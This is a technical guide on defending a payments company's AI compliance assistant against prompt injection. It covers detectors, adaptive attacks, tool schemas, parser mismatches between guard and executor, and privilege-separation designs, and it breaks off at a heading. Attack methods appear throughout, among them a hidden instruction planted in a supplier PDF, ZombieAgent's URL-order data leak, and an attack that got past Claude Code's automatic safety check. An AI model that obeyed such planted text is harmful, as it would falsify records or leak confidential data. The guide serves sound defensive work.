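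This is probably because the first tool had found thousands of rewordings of a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. So a vendor's claim to have tested against thousands of attacks means little unless the vendor also explains how the attacks differ.

Another technique marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The software might put a special character between the words of every retrieved document and instruct the model to treat text in that form as data. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it works only if the model follows the instruction.

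An injection detector is a separate program, usually a small model, that scores text before the assistant reads it. It becomes less accurate when attackers change their wording. Hashmi and colleagues studied more than 460,000 emails that participants in a public challenge had written to attack an email assistant. They trained a detector to predict which emails would get past the assistant's defences, and scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses successful attacks or raises false alarms. The detector scored 0.82 on held-out emails from the same mixture as its training data, but only 0.46 when they trained it on the challenge's first phase and tested it on the second. The second test is closer to real use, because a deployed detector always meets attacks written after its training.

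False alarms are the other difficulty. Another of their detectors flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". Adding similar harmless texts to its training data cut that rate to 0.6%, with a small loss of accuracy on one of the attack collections. The payments company would need the same correction, since some of its suppliers' security reports discuss prompt injection.

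A detector can also do damage when it correctly flags an injection. PromptGuard, a widely available detector, discards any document it flags, including the data the agent needs. Help Net Security reports that under one attack in the Waterloo experiment, an agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. A supplier who wanted to delay a review could exploit this by planting an obvious injection. The payments company would do better to send a flagged document to an analyst, who can read it and ask the supplier about the hidden line.

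None of these techniques works well against plain falsehoods, such as a claim of a retest that never happened, because such statements contain no instruction that a model could be trained to resist or a detector could find.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

The writer of a stored attack may never have seen the defence it is used to test, but a real attacker can try something, observe the result and change the text. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks bypassed all 12, most with success rates above 90%.

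Their attackers had advantages that a supplier would lack. According to Chen and colleagues, one of the methods assumes that the attacker can see everything the target model writes. Chen and colleagues' own automated attacker needed less access, but it had up to 260 trials for each pairing of a task and an attack goal. It succeeded in 58% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best fixed template. On a model that its developers had trained specifically to resist injection, it succeeded in 21.88% of cases, while the templates failed outright.

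Models trained with the Waterloo researchers' method show the same gap at lower rates. Ready-made AgentDojo attacks succeeded against these small models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on as many as 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The method is a real improvement, and the hardened Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. But testing the model with only the ready-made attacks would have made it look almost invulnerable.

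A supplier who sends the payments company three documents a year cannot make 250 attempts on its assistant, but may not need to. If the company bought the assistant from a vendor, the supplier could buy a copy and practise on it. Chen and colleagues also found that some attacks developed on one model worked on others. An outsider has less opportunity to practise on an assistant built in-house, although an employee could help.

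David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will be completely fixed, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic has described a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Later models have lower rates, but 1% is still serious when a single successful injection can send out an audit report that the company cannot recall.

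### Testing the company's own assistant

A published injection success rate describes a model in someone else's software. The payments company needs results for its own prompt, tools and documents, and it can get them with a small test.

The team begins with, say, 30 old supplier reports for which analysts have already established the correct control statuses. It copies each report and adds text meant to trigger one of the worst tool calls in the inventory, changing nothing else. The team gives the assistant the same request for both versions, in a test system with invented records and a mail server that delivers nothing outside the company.

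The clean copies reveal ordinary mistakes. If the assistant wrongly records "met" for both a poisoned report and its clean copy, the planted text probably did not cause the error. The clean runs also show how much useful work a new filter prevents, which tests using only attacks cannot show.

A script should check whether an attack succeeded by comparing the database, the outgoing mail and the export folder before and after each run. The model's final message is unreliable evidence because it may describe the analyst's task accurately but omit an extra email, or report a change that the executor refused. The script should also count harmful calls that the model proposed but other software blocked. If the model proposed 12 and the executor ran none, the controls worked, but the model was still susceptible to injection, and a gap in the controls could let harmful calls run.

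The planted texts should cover every source in the inventory, including file names and emailed replies, and should include false facts as well as instructions. The team should keep some of these texts from the developers, who may otherwise write rules that recognise the test. Someone outside the development group should also attack the assistant, revising the text after each failure, up to a fixed limit such as 250 attempts. The team should report these results separately, because a success after 180 revisions shows a weakness to repair, not how often ordinary attacks succeed.

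The team should run each case several times, since a model can produce different calls from the same context. It should repeat the whole test after any change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the software that assembles the context, where one wrong label could have the effect it had in LivePI. If a vendor hosts the model, the contract should require the vendor to give notice before replacing it. The team should also add new attacks to the test set over time. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost perfectly, and such a test can no longer show which of two models is safer.

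### How much a result of zero proves

Suppose the company runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has the same probability *p* of success and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. When no injection succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6 had no successful injections in LivePI's 50 document cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 6%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also reported none for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.3%.

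A rate of 1% can still matter. The company receives 4,800 supplier documents a year. If about one in a hundred contained planted text, it would face roughly 50 attempts, and the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39, or about 39%

Both calculations require independent trials, and repeated runs of the same document often are not independent. If the 300 trials were 30 documents run ten times each, and each document always gave the same result, the company would effectively have 30 trials and an upper bound of about 10%. Testing more documents is therefore usually more informative than rerunning the same ones.

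An injection attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against the model in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts on the hard ones achieved little.

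An adaptive attacker causes a more serious error in the opposite direction. The upper bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and an adaptive attacker looks for a different kind. An attacker who finds one may succeed with it almost every time and can reuse it in the next document.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm tested a setting of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, in which an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's permission. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, and about 4% if only the 72 scenarios were. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code, and it succeeded roughly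 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of trials.

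## Writing tool schemas and validating calls against them

No test can rule out a successful injection, so the payments company also has to limit the damage one could do. It can start with the tool schema, the machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts. A strict schema, backed by checks on the server, blocks most of the harmful calls in the company's inventory, but not the one that records a false "met".

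Developers usually write tool schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating which fields a piece of JSON may contain and which values each may have. JSON is the text format of the set_control_status call shown earlier, which consists of named fields and their values. A program called a validator checks a call against the schema.

### From a loose schema to a strict one

The company's first schema for set_control_status looked like this:

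```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier_id": {"type": "string"},
    "control_id": {"type": "string"},
    "status": {"type": "string"},
    "comment": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

This schema requires only that each field contain text if it appears. A call with no fields would pass, and a call whose status was "met, subject to a retest" would too. The executor would write that phrase into the database, and a report that counts controls by status would miss the control.

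The company first gives the status field a fixed list of values, which JSON Schema calls an enum: met, partly_met, not_met and not_determined. Including not_determined means the model doesn't have to guess when a report doesn't cover a control. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model always tries to fit the schema, and may invent an answer when the input is unrelated to the schema.

Next, the company makes every field required. If a field is optional, two programs may interpret its absence differently.

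JSON Schema also accepts fields that a schema doesn't declare, unless the schema sets additionalProperties to false. Suppose the executor copies every field of a call into the control's record, and the record has a reviewed_by column. A call with an extra reviewed_by field could then record an analyst's sign-off that never happened. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers, and every one accepted undeclared fields.

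The comment field is harder to restrict. A maxLength of 200 characters would stop the assistant from pasting in a whole audit report, but it would still leave room for a sentence of confidential data or an instruction that the assistant reads in a later session. So the company removes the field. The server can record which report the assistant was working from, and the assistant can explain the change in its reply to the analyst.

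That leaves the two identifiers. A pattern can require "SUP-" followed by four digits, but a competitor's identifier has the same form. OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments their code already has. The analyst opens SUP-0217's review before asking for anything, so the server already has the supplier's identifier and the model doesn't need to provide it.

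The company also decides that the assistant may change a status only where the control has an open finding, and leaves other controls to the analysts. The record of a finding names its supplier and its control, so one finding_id can replace both identifiers. In the running example, the backup-encryption control has a finding open from the previous year's audit. The strict schema is now shorter in content than the loose one:

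```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "finding_id": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^FND-[0-9]{4}$"
    },
    "status": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["met", "partly_met", "not_met", "not_determined"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["finding_id", "status"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A validator can confirm that the finding ID FND-0412 has the right form. The server then looks up the finding and confirms that it exists, is still open and belongs to the supplier under review, and that the analyst who made the request has permission to change it. A fixed schema cannot contain these checks because they depend on the database and on who is asking.

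A developer could instead build a new schema for each review that permits only that supplier's finding identifiers. This is a reasonable addition, because the model then cannot name any other finding. The server must still look up the finding, since a colleague may close it while the assistant is working. The identifiers should be meaningless codes. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that Anthropic stores schemas separately for up to 24 hours, without the protection it gives to health information in prompts, and tells developers to keep such information out of schemas. A bank would be wise to keep customers' names out of them too.

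### Narrow tools

A strict schema does little to protect a general-purpose tool. The KYC assistant proposed by Nie and colleagues has a tool that accepts any database query. Even if its schema required one field and forbade all others, that field could still contain a command to delete every customer. OpenAI offers "custom tools", which take free text from the model instead of JSON fields. A developer can restrict the text with a formal grammar, but a grammar that permits only safe queries is much harder to write correctly than a list of four statuses.

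A tool called update_record, with fields for the table, the column and the new value, would have the same weakness. An attacker who controlled its arguments could change anything the executor's database account can change. The company would be safer with a separate tool for each kind of change, each using a database account that can write only to the columns that tool needs.

The company could go further and split set_control_status into two tools, one that records "met" and one that records the other three statuses. A supplier has little to gain from a call to the second tool, which would only make the supplier's own record worse. The company could then apply the checks that take the most work, such as human approval, to the first tool.

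This splitting has a limit. OpenAI suggests offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because models choose less accurately from a long list. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in one request. The payments company has six tools, well below both figures.

### What strict modes guarantee

Model providers can enforce part of a schema while the model is writing. In a strict mode, the provider's software excludes tokens that would break the schema at each step, and the model generates one of the remaining tokens. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this grammar-constrained sampling and guarantees that the tool's name is valid and its inputs match the schema.

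Once the model starts the status field, it can therefore write only one of the four permitted values, whatever hidden text a PDF contains. Hidden text can still make "met" more likely than "not_met", because the schema allows both.

Developers should confirm that strict mode is on. OpenAI recommends it for every function, but its Chat Completions interface leaves it off by default. Its Responses interface converts a schema to the strict form when it can and otherwise falls back to "best-effort" calls. A developer who explicitly requests strict mode gets an error for an unsuitable schema, which is safer than an unnoticed fallback.

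The main limits differ between the two providers:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared fields | Schema must forbid them | Schema must forbid them |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | None, though a field may accept an empty value |
| Length limits on text | Not supported | Not among the listed text constraints |
| Ranges for numbers | Not supported | Supported, except on fine-tuned models |
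| Fixed lists of values | Capital letters may differ from the schema | Up to 1,000 values per schema |
| Refused or cut-off responses | May not match the schema | May not match the schema |

Google's *Structured output* describes how to make Gemini models follow a JSON Schema, including for tool inputs. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* explains that the developer's application runs the function.

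Because of these gaps, the server has to validate every call against the full schema, whichever provider it comes from. For example, search_documents takes a query, which the company wants to limit to 200 characters. Anthropic's service returns an error if the schema contains that limit, so the company needs one schema for the provider and a fuller one for its own server. It should generate both from the same source, because otherwise someone may update one and not the other.

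Capital letters are a smaller problem. Anthropic says its models may return a listed value with different capitals, usually in a word that follows a space, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing values. The company's four values contain no spaces or capitals, so this should be rare. Its server can refuse "Met", because two programs may have to agree on what a call means.

A compliance tool still needs to validate calls made in strict mode, even though Anthropic lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" among the mode's benefits. That claim is fair for wrong types and missing fields, which used to crash programs. But the provider does not know which findings belong to SUP-0217, and strict mode has no effect on software that alters a call after the model writes it.

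### Counting the calls that remain

Suppose that 40 findings are open across all the company's suppliers. If the assistant could change any of them, four statuses would give:

40 × 4 = 160 possible calls

SUP-0217 has five open findings. Once the server refuses findings from other suppliers, the number falls to:

5 × 4 = 20 possible calls

One bit is a single yes-or-no choice, so choosing one of 160 calls takes log₂ 160 ≈ 7.3 bits, and choosing one of 20 takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. A keyboard has about 95 printable characters, so 200 characters in the comment field could carry 200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits.

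The number of bits is the most information one call can carry, which matters when the attacker wants to leak data. It is a much weaker measure of other harms. Limiting the tool to one supplier removed 140 calls, including every call that would damage a competitor's record. But each of the five findings has only one correct status, so 15 of the remaining 20 calls are wrong.

One of those 15 calls marks SUP-0217's backup encryption as met. It has the right fields, a permitted status and a real, open finding that belongs to the right supplier. Strict mode, the validator and the lookup all let it through, and they have to, because the same call could be correct in another year. To catch it, the company has to check whether the call fits the task and where its values came from.

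### Free text, file names and addresses

Some arguments, such as the wording of an evidence request or the name of an exported file, can take too many values for the company to list.

A message can leak any confidential text in the assistant's context, and a length limit only slows the leak. A file name can also leak data. If the executor treats the name as a path, the name can direct the file to a different folder. The name may also enter the context of another assistant that later lists the folder's contents.

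Checking an address's format doesn't show that the address is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI can both require a field to have the form of an email address, but an attacker's address also has that form. Opening a web address sends the address itself to whoever runs the site, so any data in it leaks even if no page exists there.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports that the security company Radware found a way to make ChatGPT's research agent leak a user's email by adding it to a web address. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open only addresses that exactly matched those it had received.

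Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, then got around the rule with an attack he called ZombieAgent. The attacker's email supplied a set of fixed web addresses, and injected instructions made ChatGPT encode the stolen text in which addresses it opened and in what order. ChatGPT didn't alter the addresses, so every request obeyed the rule. Babo reported the vulnerability in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

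A list of approved websites would have blocked the attacker's addresses, so a company should write such lists itself and never take them from a document. But the same trick could work with any series of permitted values that an outsider can observe. Suppose suppliers can see their statuses on a web portal. If the assistant could change SUP-0217's statuses any number of times, 100 changes at 4.3 bits each could carry about 54 characters of ordinary text, enough for a password.

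The company can prevent most of this by allowing one change per finding in each review. The supplier then sees one of 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of statuses, which gives it 10 bits in total, plus a little more if it can see the order of the changes. The attack would be elaborate, but the limit causes almost no inconvenience because analysts seldom need to change the same status twice in one review.

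For messages, names and addresses, the safest approach is to take the argument away from the model. The server takes the recipient's address from the supplier's record, writes the email from a template, and chooses the file's name and folder. The six tools then look like this:

| Tool | Arguments the model still supplies | What the server supplies or checks | Worst call that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
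| search_documents | Query of up to 200 characters | Searches only the documents of the supplier under review | Retrieves a second planted passage |
| read_document | Document identifier | Document belongs to that supplier | Opens a second planted file |
| set_control_status | Finding identifier, status | Finding is open and belongs to that supplier | Marks a failed control as met |
| close_finding | Finding identifier, reason from a fixed list | Same checks as for set_control_status | Closes a problem that still exists |
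| request_evidence | Type of document, from a fixed list | Recipient's address and the wording of the email | Sends an unwanted request, which could warn a supplier under investigation |
| export_file | Type of report, from a fixed list | File name, folder and who may open it | Makes an unnecessary copy inside the company |

The large leaks in the first inventory are gone. The assistant can no longer fetch a competitor's audit report, and it has no field in which to send one. It is also less flexible, so an analyst who wants to ask a supplier an unusual question now has to write the email personally.

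### When the guard and the executor read a call differently

All these checks assume that the executor runs the same call the guard checked. In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz showed that this assumption can fail even when both programs work as their developers intended.

A tool call is sent as text, which the provider's software, the agent framework, the guard and the executor may each parse into fields and values. The JSON standard recommends unique field names but doesn't specify how a parser should handle repeated ones. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. Some also treat field names that differ only in capitalization as the same. If a call contained two conflicting values for the status, the guard could approve "not_met" and the executor could record "met". The guard would also log "not_met", so a later reviewer would find nothing wrong.

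The researchers gave identical inputs to 17 configurations of widely used software, 12 parsers and five schema validators. Of the 55 pairs of parsers in real use, 43 read at least one repeated or disguised field name differently. Two official MCP software kits read field names the same way, but on 21 of 22 inputs with very large or oddly written numbers, one kit accepted the call and the other refused it.

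They then turned some of these disagreements into attacks. In one attack on a simulated airline, the guard approved cancelling a customer's own booking, but the executor cancelled a different customer's booking and refunded $1,203. The log recorded only the approved cancellation.

#### Differences that need no attacker

Components can also disagree in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz checked 4,693 distinct schemas from the public servers in their survey. For 558 (11.9%), different components produced different arguments or verdicts. In 17 cases, the validators disagreed about whether the schema was valid. The other 541 involved default values, which some components fill in and others ignore.

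Models often leave out optional fields. Five of the six commercial models in the study omitted one such field in all 40 of their calls. Suppose close_finding had an optional field, notify_supplier, that defaulted to true. If a model omitted it, the guard would check a call that appeared only to close a finding. The executor would then fill in the default and also email the supplier, which could be serious during an investigation.

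Each of the 558 schemas is a vulnerability only if a guard's decision depends on the difference. Still, the company can avoid this type of disagreement completely by making every field required and using no defaults, as its strict schema already does.

#### What position an attacker needs

The airline attack works only if the attacker can rewrite a call on its way from the model to the guard, for instance by taking over a gateway that passes traffic between a company and its model providers. A supplier who sends in a PDF does not have that access.

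The supplier's position is much weaker. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz planted instructions in documents for ten models to copy repeated or disguised field names into their calls, but no model put one into the structure of a call. For seven of the ten, the researchers could see only the values that a provider or router passed on, not the model's exact text, so the result covers the models and those services together.

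The models did copy such material into an argument that contained JSON text. When the researchers replayed those calls through a guard and an executor that parse field names differently, the executor ran the attacker's value in 82 of 84 cases. In their survey, they found 24 tools that take JSON text inside an argument. The payments company's tools do not, and the company should keep them that way.

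Someone who runs an outside tool server can also extract data by adding a field to a tool's schema. The researchers set up a server that imitated a legitimate file-reading tool and added one required field to its schema. A shared note told the model what to put in the field. In 29 of 30 trials, the model filled it with the name of the user's computer, and the guard neither blocked nor logged the call. When the user's requests were more neutral, this fell to 23 of 30. The guard was checking calls against the legitimate tool's schema, which accepted undeclared fields. When the researchers set `additionalProperties` to false in the guard's copy and replayed 207 calls with an added field, the guard refused them all.

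So the supplier risks in this study are small for a company that writes its own tools and closes its schemas. They are greater if the company buys a gateway, connects tools from outside providers, or lets several vendors' products handle the same call.

#### Parse once and pass the result on

Strict validation does not solve the problem, because the validator checks only one reading of the text. The researchers built 7,412 inputs designed to make parsers disagree. With one pairing of guard and executor, 361 of them triggered the attacker's action when there was no defence, and 352 still did after strict validation. When the guard parsed the call carefully but forwarded the original text, all 361 still succeeded, because the executor parsed the text again.

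Comparing two parsers' results worked better, but it caught only the differences between those two. Fixing one disagreement at a time has a similar weakness. The official MCP SDK for Go ignored the difference between capital and lowercase letters until its developers switched to another parser, which turned out to misread a different kind of disguised name.

The fix that worked was to parse the original text only once. The software turns the call into an object, keeps only the fields in the approved schema, and passes that object to the guard. The executor then runs the same object. Because it never receives the original text, it cannot parse the call differently from the guard.

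This is simple if the guard and the executor are parts of one program. If they run on separate machines, the guard has to turn the object back into text to send it over the network. It writes the text in a standard form with each field exactly once, and adds a cryptographic seal that covers the call and its identifying number. The executor checks the seal before it parses anything, and refuses the call if anyone has changed it.

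With this design, none of the 7,412 inputs triggered the attacker's action on any of six pairings of guard and executor. The design also blocked none of the 1,120 ordinary calls that the researchers collected from commercial models. Each part of the design was necessary. When the researchers stopped removing undeclared fields, 48 inputs succeeded against one executor, and when they left JSON text inside arguments unparsed, up to 148 succeeded.

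The result is convincing for this type of attack, but the researchers designed both the attacks and the defence, and other people may find inputs they missed. Their version also does not check the types of values and cannot handle schemas that offer alternative sets of fields. A company therefore still needs a validator, which should check the parsed object and not the original text. The defence also does nothing about the false "met", which every parser reads in the same way.

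The researchers' software removes an undeclared field and runs the rest of the call. The payments company's server should instead refuse the whole call, because an undeclared field in a compliance tool is a sign of a bug or an attack. The server should also refuse calls with repeated field names, or with names that differ from the schema only in their capitals.

Someone evaluating a product can ask the vendor whether the executor receives the original text of a call or the version the guard approved. A vendor who cannot answer has probably not considered the problem.

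### Handling a refused call

When a call fails a check, the server should leave the database unchanged, log the refusal and return a short error message to the model. It should not try to guess the intended call.

Many programs try to repair malformed calls because their developers wanted to avoid crashes. LangChain, a popular agent framework, has a parser for incomplete calls. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut a call off in the middle of the number 12, the parser completed it with the value 1, which nobody had sent. A compliance tool could make worse repairs, such as turning "met, subject to a retest" into "met" or replacing a mistyped finding identifier with the nearest real one. The record would then contain a decision that neither the model nor the analyst had made, and the log would not show that there had been any doubt.

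Anthropic marks responses that reach the length limit or in which the model refuses to continue, but they arrive with the same "success" code as any other response. The server therefore has to read the marker before validating a call, and discard an incomplete call even if the part that arrived is valid.

The error message should give the model enough information, such as the list of permitted statuses, to correct an ordinary mistake, but it should not repeat the rejected text. It should also be identical for a finding that does not exist and one that belongs to another supplier. Otherwise, injected instructions could make the model use the refusals to work out which findings other suppliers have.

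Retries need a limit because the planted text is still in the context each time the model runs again. Two retries are probably enough for a formatting mistake, which strict mode should make rare. If a call names another supplier's finding, the server should stop the task without a retry and pass it to an analyst, along with the document the assistant had just read.

A model may also produce several calls at once, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will. If the first call closes a finding and the server refuses the second, the analyst could be left with a half-finished change. The company can avoid this by turning off simultaneous calls for tools that change records, which OpenAI allows, or by refusing the whole group when one call fails.

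The server, not the model, should notify the analyst of a refusal. With about 300 changes a month, even a 2% refusal rate would mean only about six cases. Someone should review them all and check whether several follow documents from the same supplier.

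## Separating document reading from tool use, and checking where values came from

The strict schema allows 20 status changes for SUP-0217, including one that marks its unencrypted backups as met. The hidden line in the supplier's PDF can still cause that call, because the model that chooses the call also reads the PDF. A developer can have a second model without tools read the documents, fix the sequence of calls before any model opens a document, or label each value with its source and have a guard check the labels. Most published systems combine these measures.

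### A reading model without tools

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model calls the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool by name without seeing the contents.

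This is enough for forwarding a summary, but not for choosing an action that depends on a document's contents. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the acting model see some of the answers. The reading model may return only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can hold a sentence. Lists of values must be short, since a long list of numbers could spell out text.

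At the payments company, the reading model might return this after reading the audit report:

```json
{
  "test_result": "failed",
  "page": 14
}
```

The schema allows four results: passed, partly passed, failed and not covered. The acting model receives the analyst's request, the finding's identifier and the result. The page number goes straight to the analyst, who can look up the passage. If the hidden line contained an instruction to export data or change another finding, only the reading model would receive it, and that model has no tool to call and no output field that could carry the instruction.

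The hidden line could still make the reading model answer "passed", and the acting model would then record "met". The supplier can now influence only which of four answers is given about one finding, but the answer it wants is among them.

The design also fails if untrusted text reaches the acting model another way. In the company's first version, file names and search results go directly into that model's context. The company would have to replace the file names with its own document numbers and send the search results to the reading model.

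Jacob and colleagues compared ordinary assistants with divided ones on three kinds of work. Under attack, an ordinary scheduling assistant leaked private calendar entries in 63% of its email threads. The divided one leaked none and booked meetings about as reliably (in 91% of threads, against 90% for the ordinary one). Dividing a bug-fixing assistant cut the attack success rate from 98.9% to zero, but it also cut the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%. A bug report often explains the problem in prose, and much of that explanation is lost when the reading model can return only categories and line numbers.

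Recording a control's status is more like choosing a meeting time than fixing a bug, so the payments company should lose little by separating reading from tool use for routine updates. It would lose more where the auditor's exact wording matters, for example when the auditor writes that backups failed at only one of two data centres. The reading model can store that passage in a variable that only the analyst can open.

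In the third test, which used a shopping assistant, the reading model scored each customer review from 0 to 10 and the acting model used the median, so one dishonest reviewer could have little effect on the result. An assessment of a supplier usually relies on a single audit report, so it lacks this protection.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a looser version. Before each tool call, a model states what data it expects and in what format, then extracts only that data from the result. With an extra check for long passages, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, though all the attacks tested were built from three fixed templates. The extracted data may include free text, so this method depends on a model's judgement and lacks the guarantee that a fixed list gives.

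### A plan fixed before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, gives a clear account of how it works. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request alone. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program, calls the tools and sends documents to a reading model. For the analyst's request, the program might look like this:

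```python
report = latest_audit_report(supplier)
result = ask_reader(
    report,
    "What is the status of backup encryption?",
    ["met", "partly_met", "not_met", "not_determined"],
)
set_control_status("FND-0412", result)
```

The program is complete before the interpreter opens the PDF, so the hidden line can change only the value of `result`. It cannot add a call to `export_file` or change which finding the program updates.

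CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks these records. The payments company could write a policy that rejects a status of "met" when that value came from a document the supplier sent. Without that policy, the interpreter would record the false status.

A fixed plan requires a request that determines the steps, such as "update this control from the latest report". If the request is "read this report and deal with anything important", the steps depend on what the report says. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes the same objection to fixed plans in software engineering, where an agent has to inspect results and revise its strategy. An analyst can get around the problem by asking for a list of the report's exceptions and then requesting each change separately. This takes longer, but the analyst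 can question what the report says and decides which changes to request.

In the usually cited 2025 result, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*). *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL again on mostly small, newer models, and CaMeL completed fewer than 70% of tasks. That test used three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, so the two results are not directly comparable.

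CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters in the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), because the planning model has to write a whole program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will complete more tasks as models improve at planning and writing code. This is plausible, but a buyer should measure it. The payments company can run its 30 clean test reports through both designs and compare the results.

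*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also describes an injection that starts in a database record and passes from one agent to another. If the second agent treats the injected text as its user's request, the attacker influences the program its planner writes. The company should treat anything one agent passes to another as a document, not as an instruction.

### Labels that follow each value

CaMeL's records of where a value came from are a form of provenance label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft around such labels. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it.

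When software combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the company's analysts may read the audit reports of SUP-0217 and a competing supplier, but each supplier may read only its own. Only the analysts may read a message based on both reports, so the guard would block emailing it to either supplier.

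Nobody can reliably tell which part of a context influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. Before a tool call runs, the guard applies two main rules: a call with serious consequences may run only if its label is trusted, and data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

With these rules alone, an assistant could do little after opening its first supplier document. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted data in variables and keeping it out of the planning model's context. The planning model can query a separate reading model about a variable, or open the variable itself, which triggers the restrictions.

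A FIDES label can also record a value's type. A policy may then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence an important call, on the grounds that one bit is too small to carry an instruction. This is sensible in an email assistant but dangerous in a compliance tool, where the supplier may need to influence only one yes-or-no answer. The payments company should not exempt a status from the rules just because it is short.

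Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected assistant. None succeeded when FIDES enforced its rules, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policy allowed. However, FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected assistant. Many of those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

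In one successful test, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged a large payment suspicious from its amount, without opening the untrusted description. The guard allowed the change because no untrusted text had entered the context. A compliance assistant that guessed a control's status without opening the report would pass the same integrity check, so the payments company's guard should also require each status to come from a specific document.

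The payments company's inventory already names who can write to each source, so it can supply the first labels. Keeping a label when data moves is harder, for example when a program copies fields from a supplier's report into the company's database. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives an example with confidential data, in which an agent loads a password while debugging and later includes it in an email. Each call matches what the user wanted, but the password should not have moved from the first to the second.

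#### Letting the planner see the rules

In FIDES, the planning model isn't given the guard's rules, so it sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily, and the guard then blocks its next call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES to correct this by giving the planner the labels and the rules. The planner must also explain why it needs a variable before opening it.

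The planner can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human decision, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an assistant that needed approval for every consequential call. Kolluri and colleagues counted the decisions a person would have to make and assumed, without testing real reviewers, that the person would make them correctly.

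An analyst who saw only the visible page of the poisoned PDF might endorse the whole file, and the hidden line would then be trusted too. The payments company should ask analysts to endorse a single extracted value, such as "passed, page 14", and never a whole document.

#### Using a model as the guard

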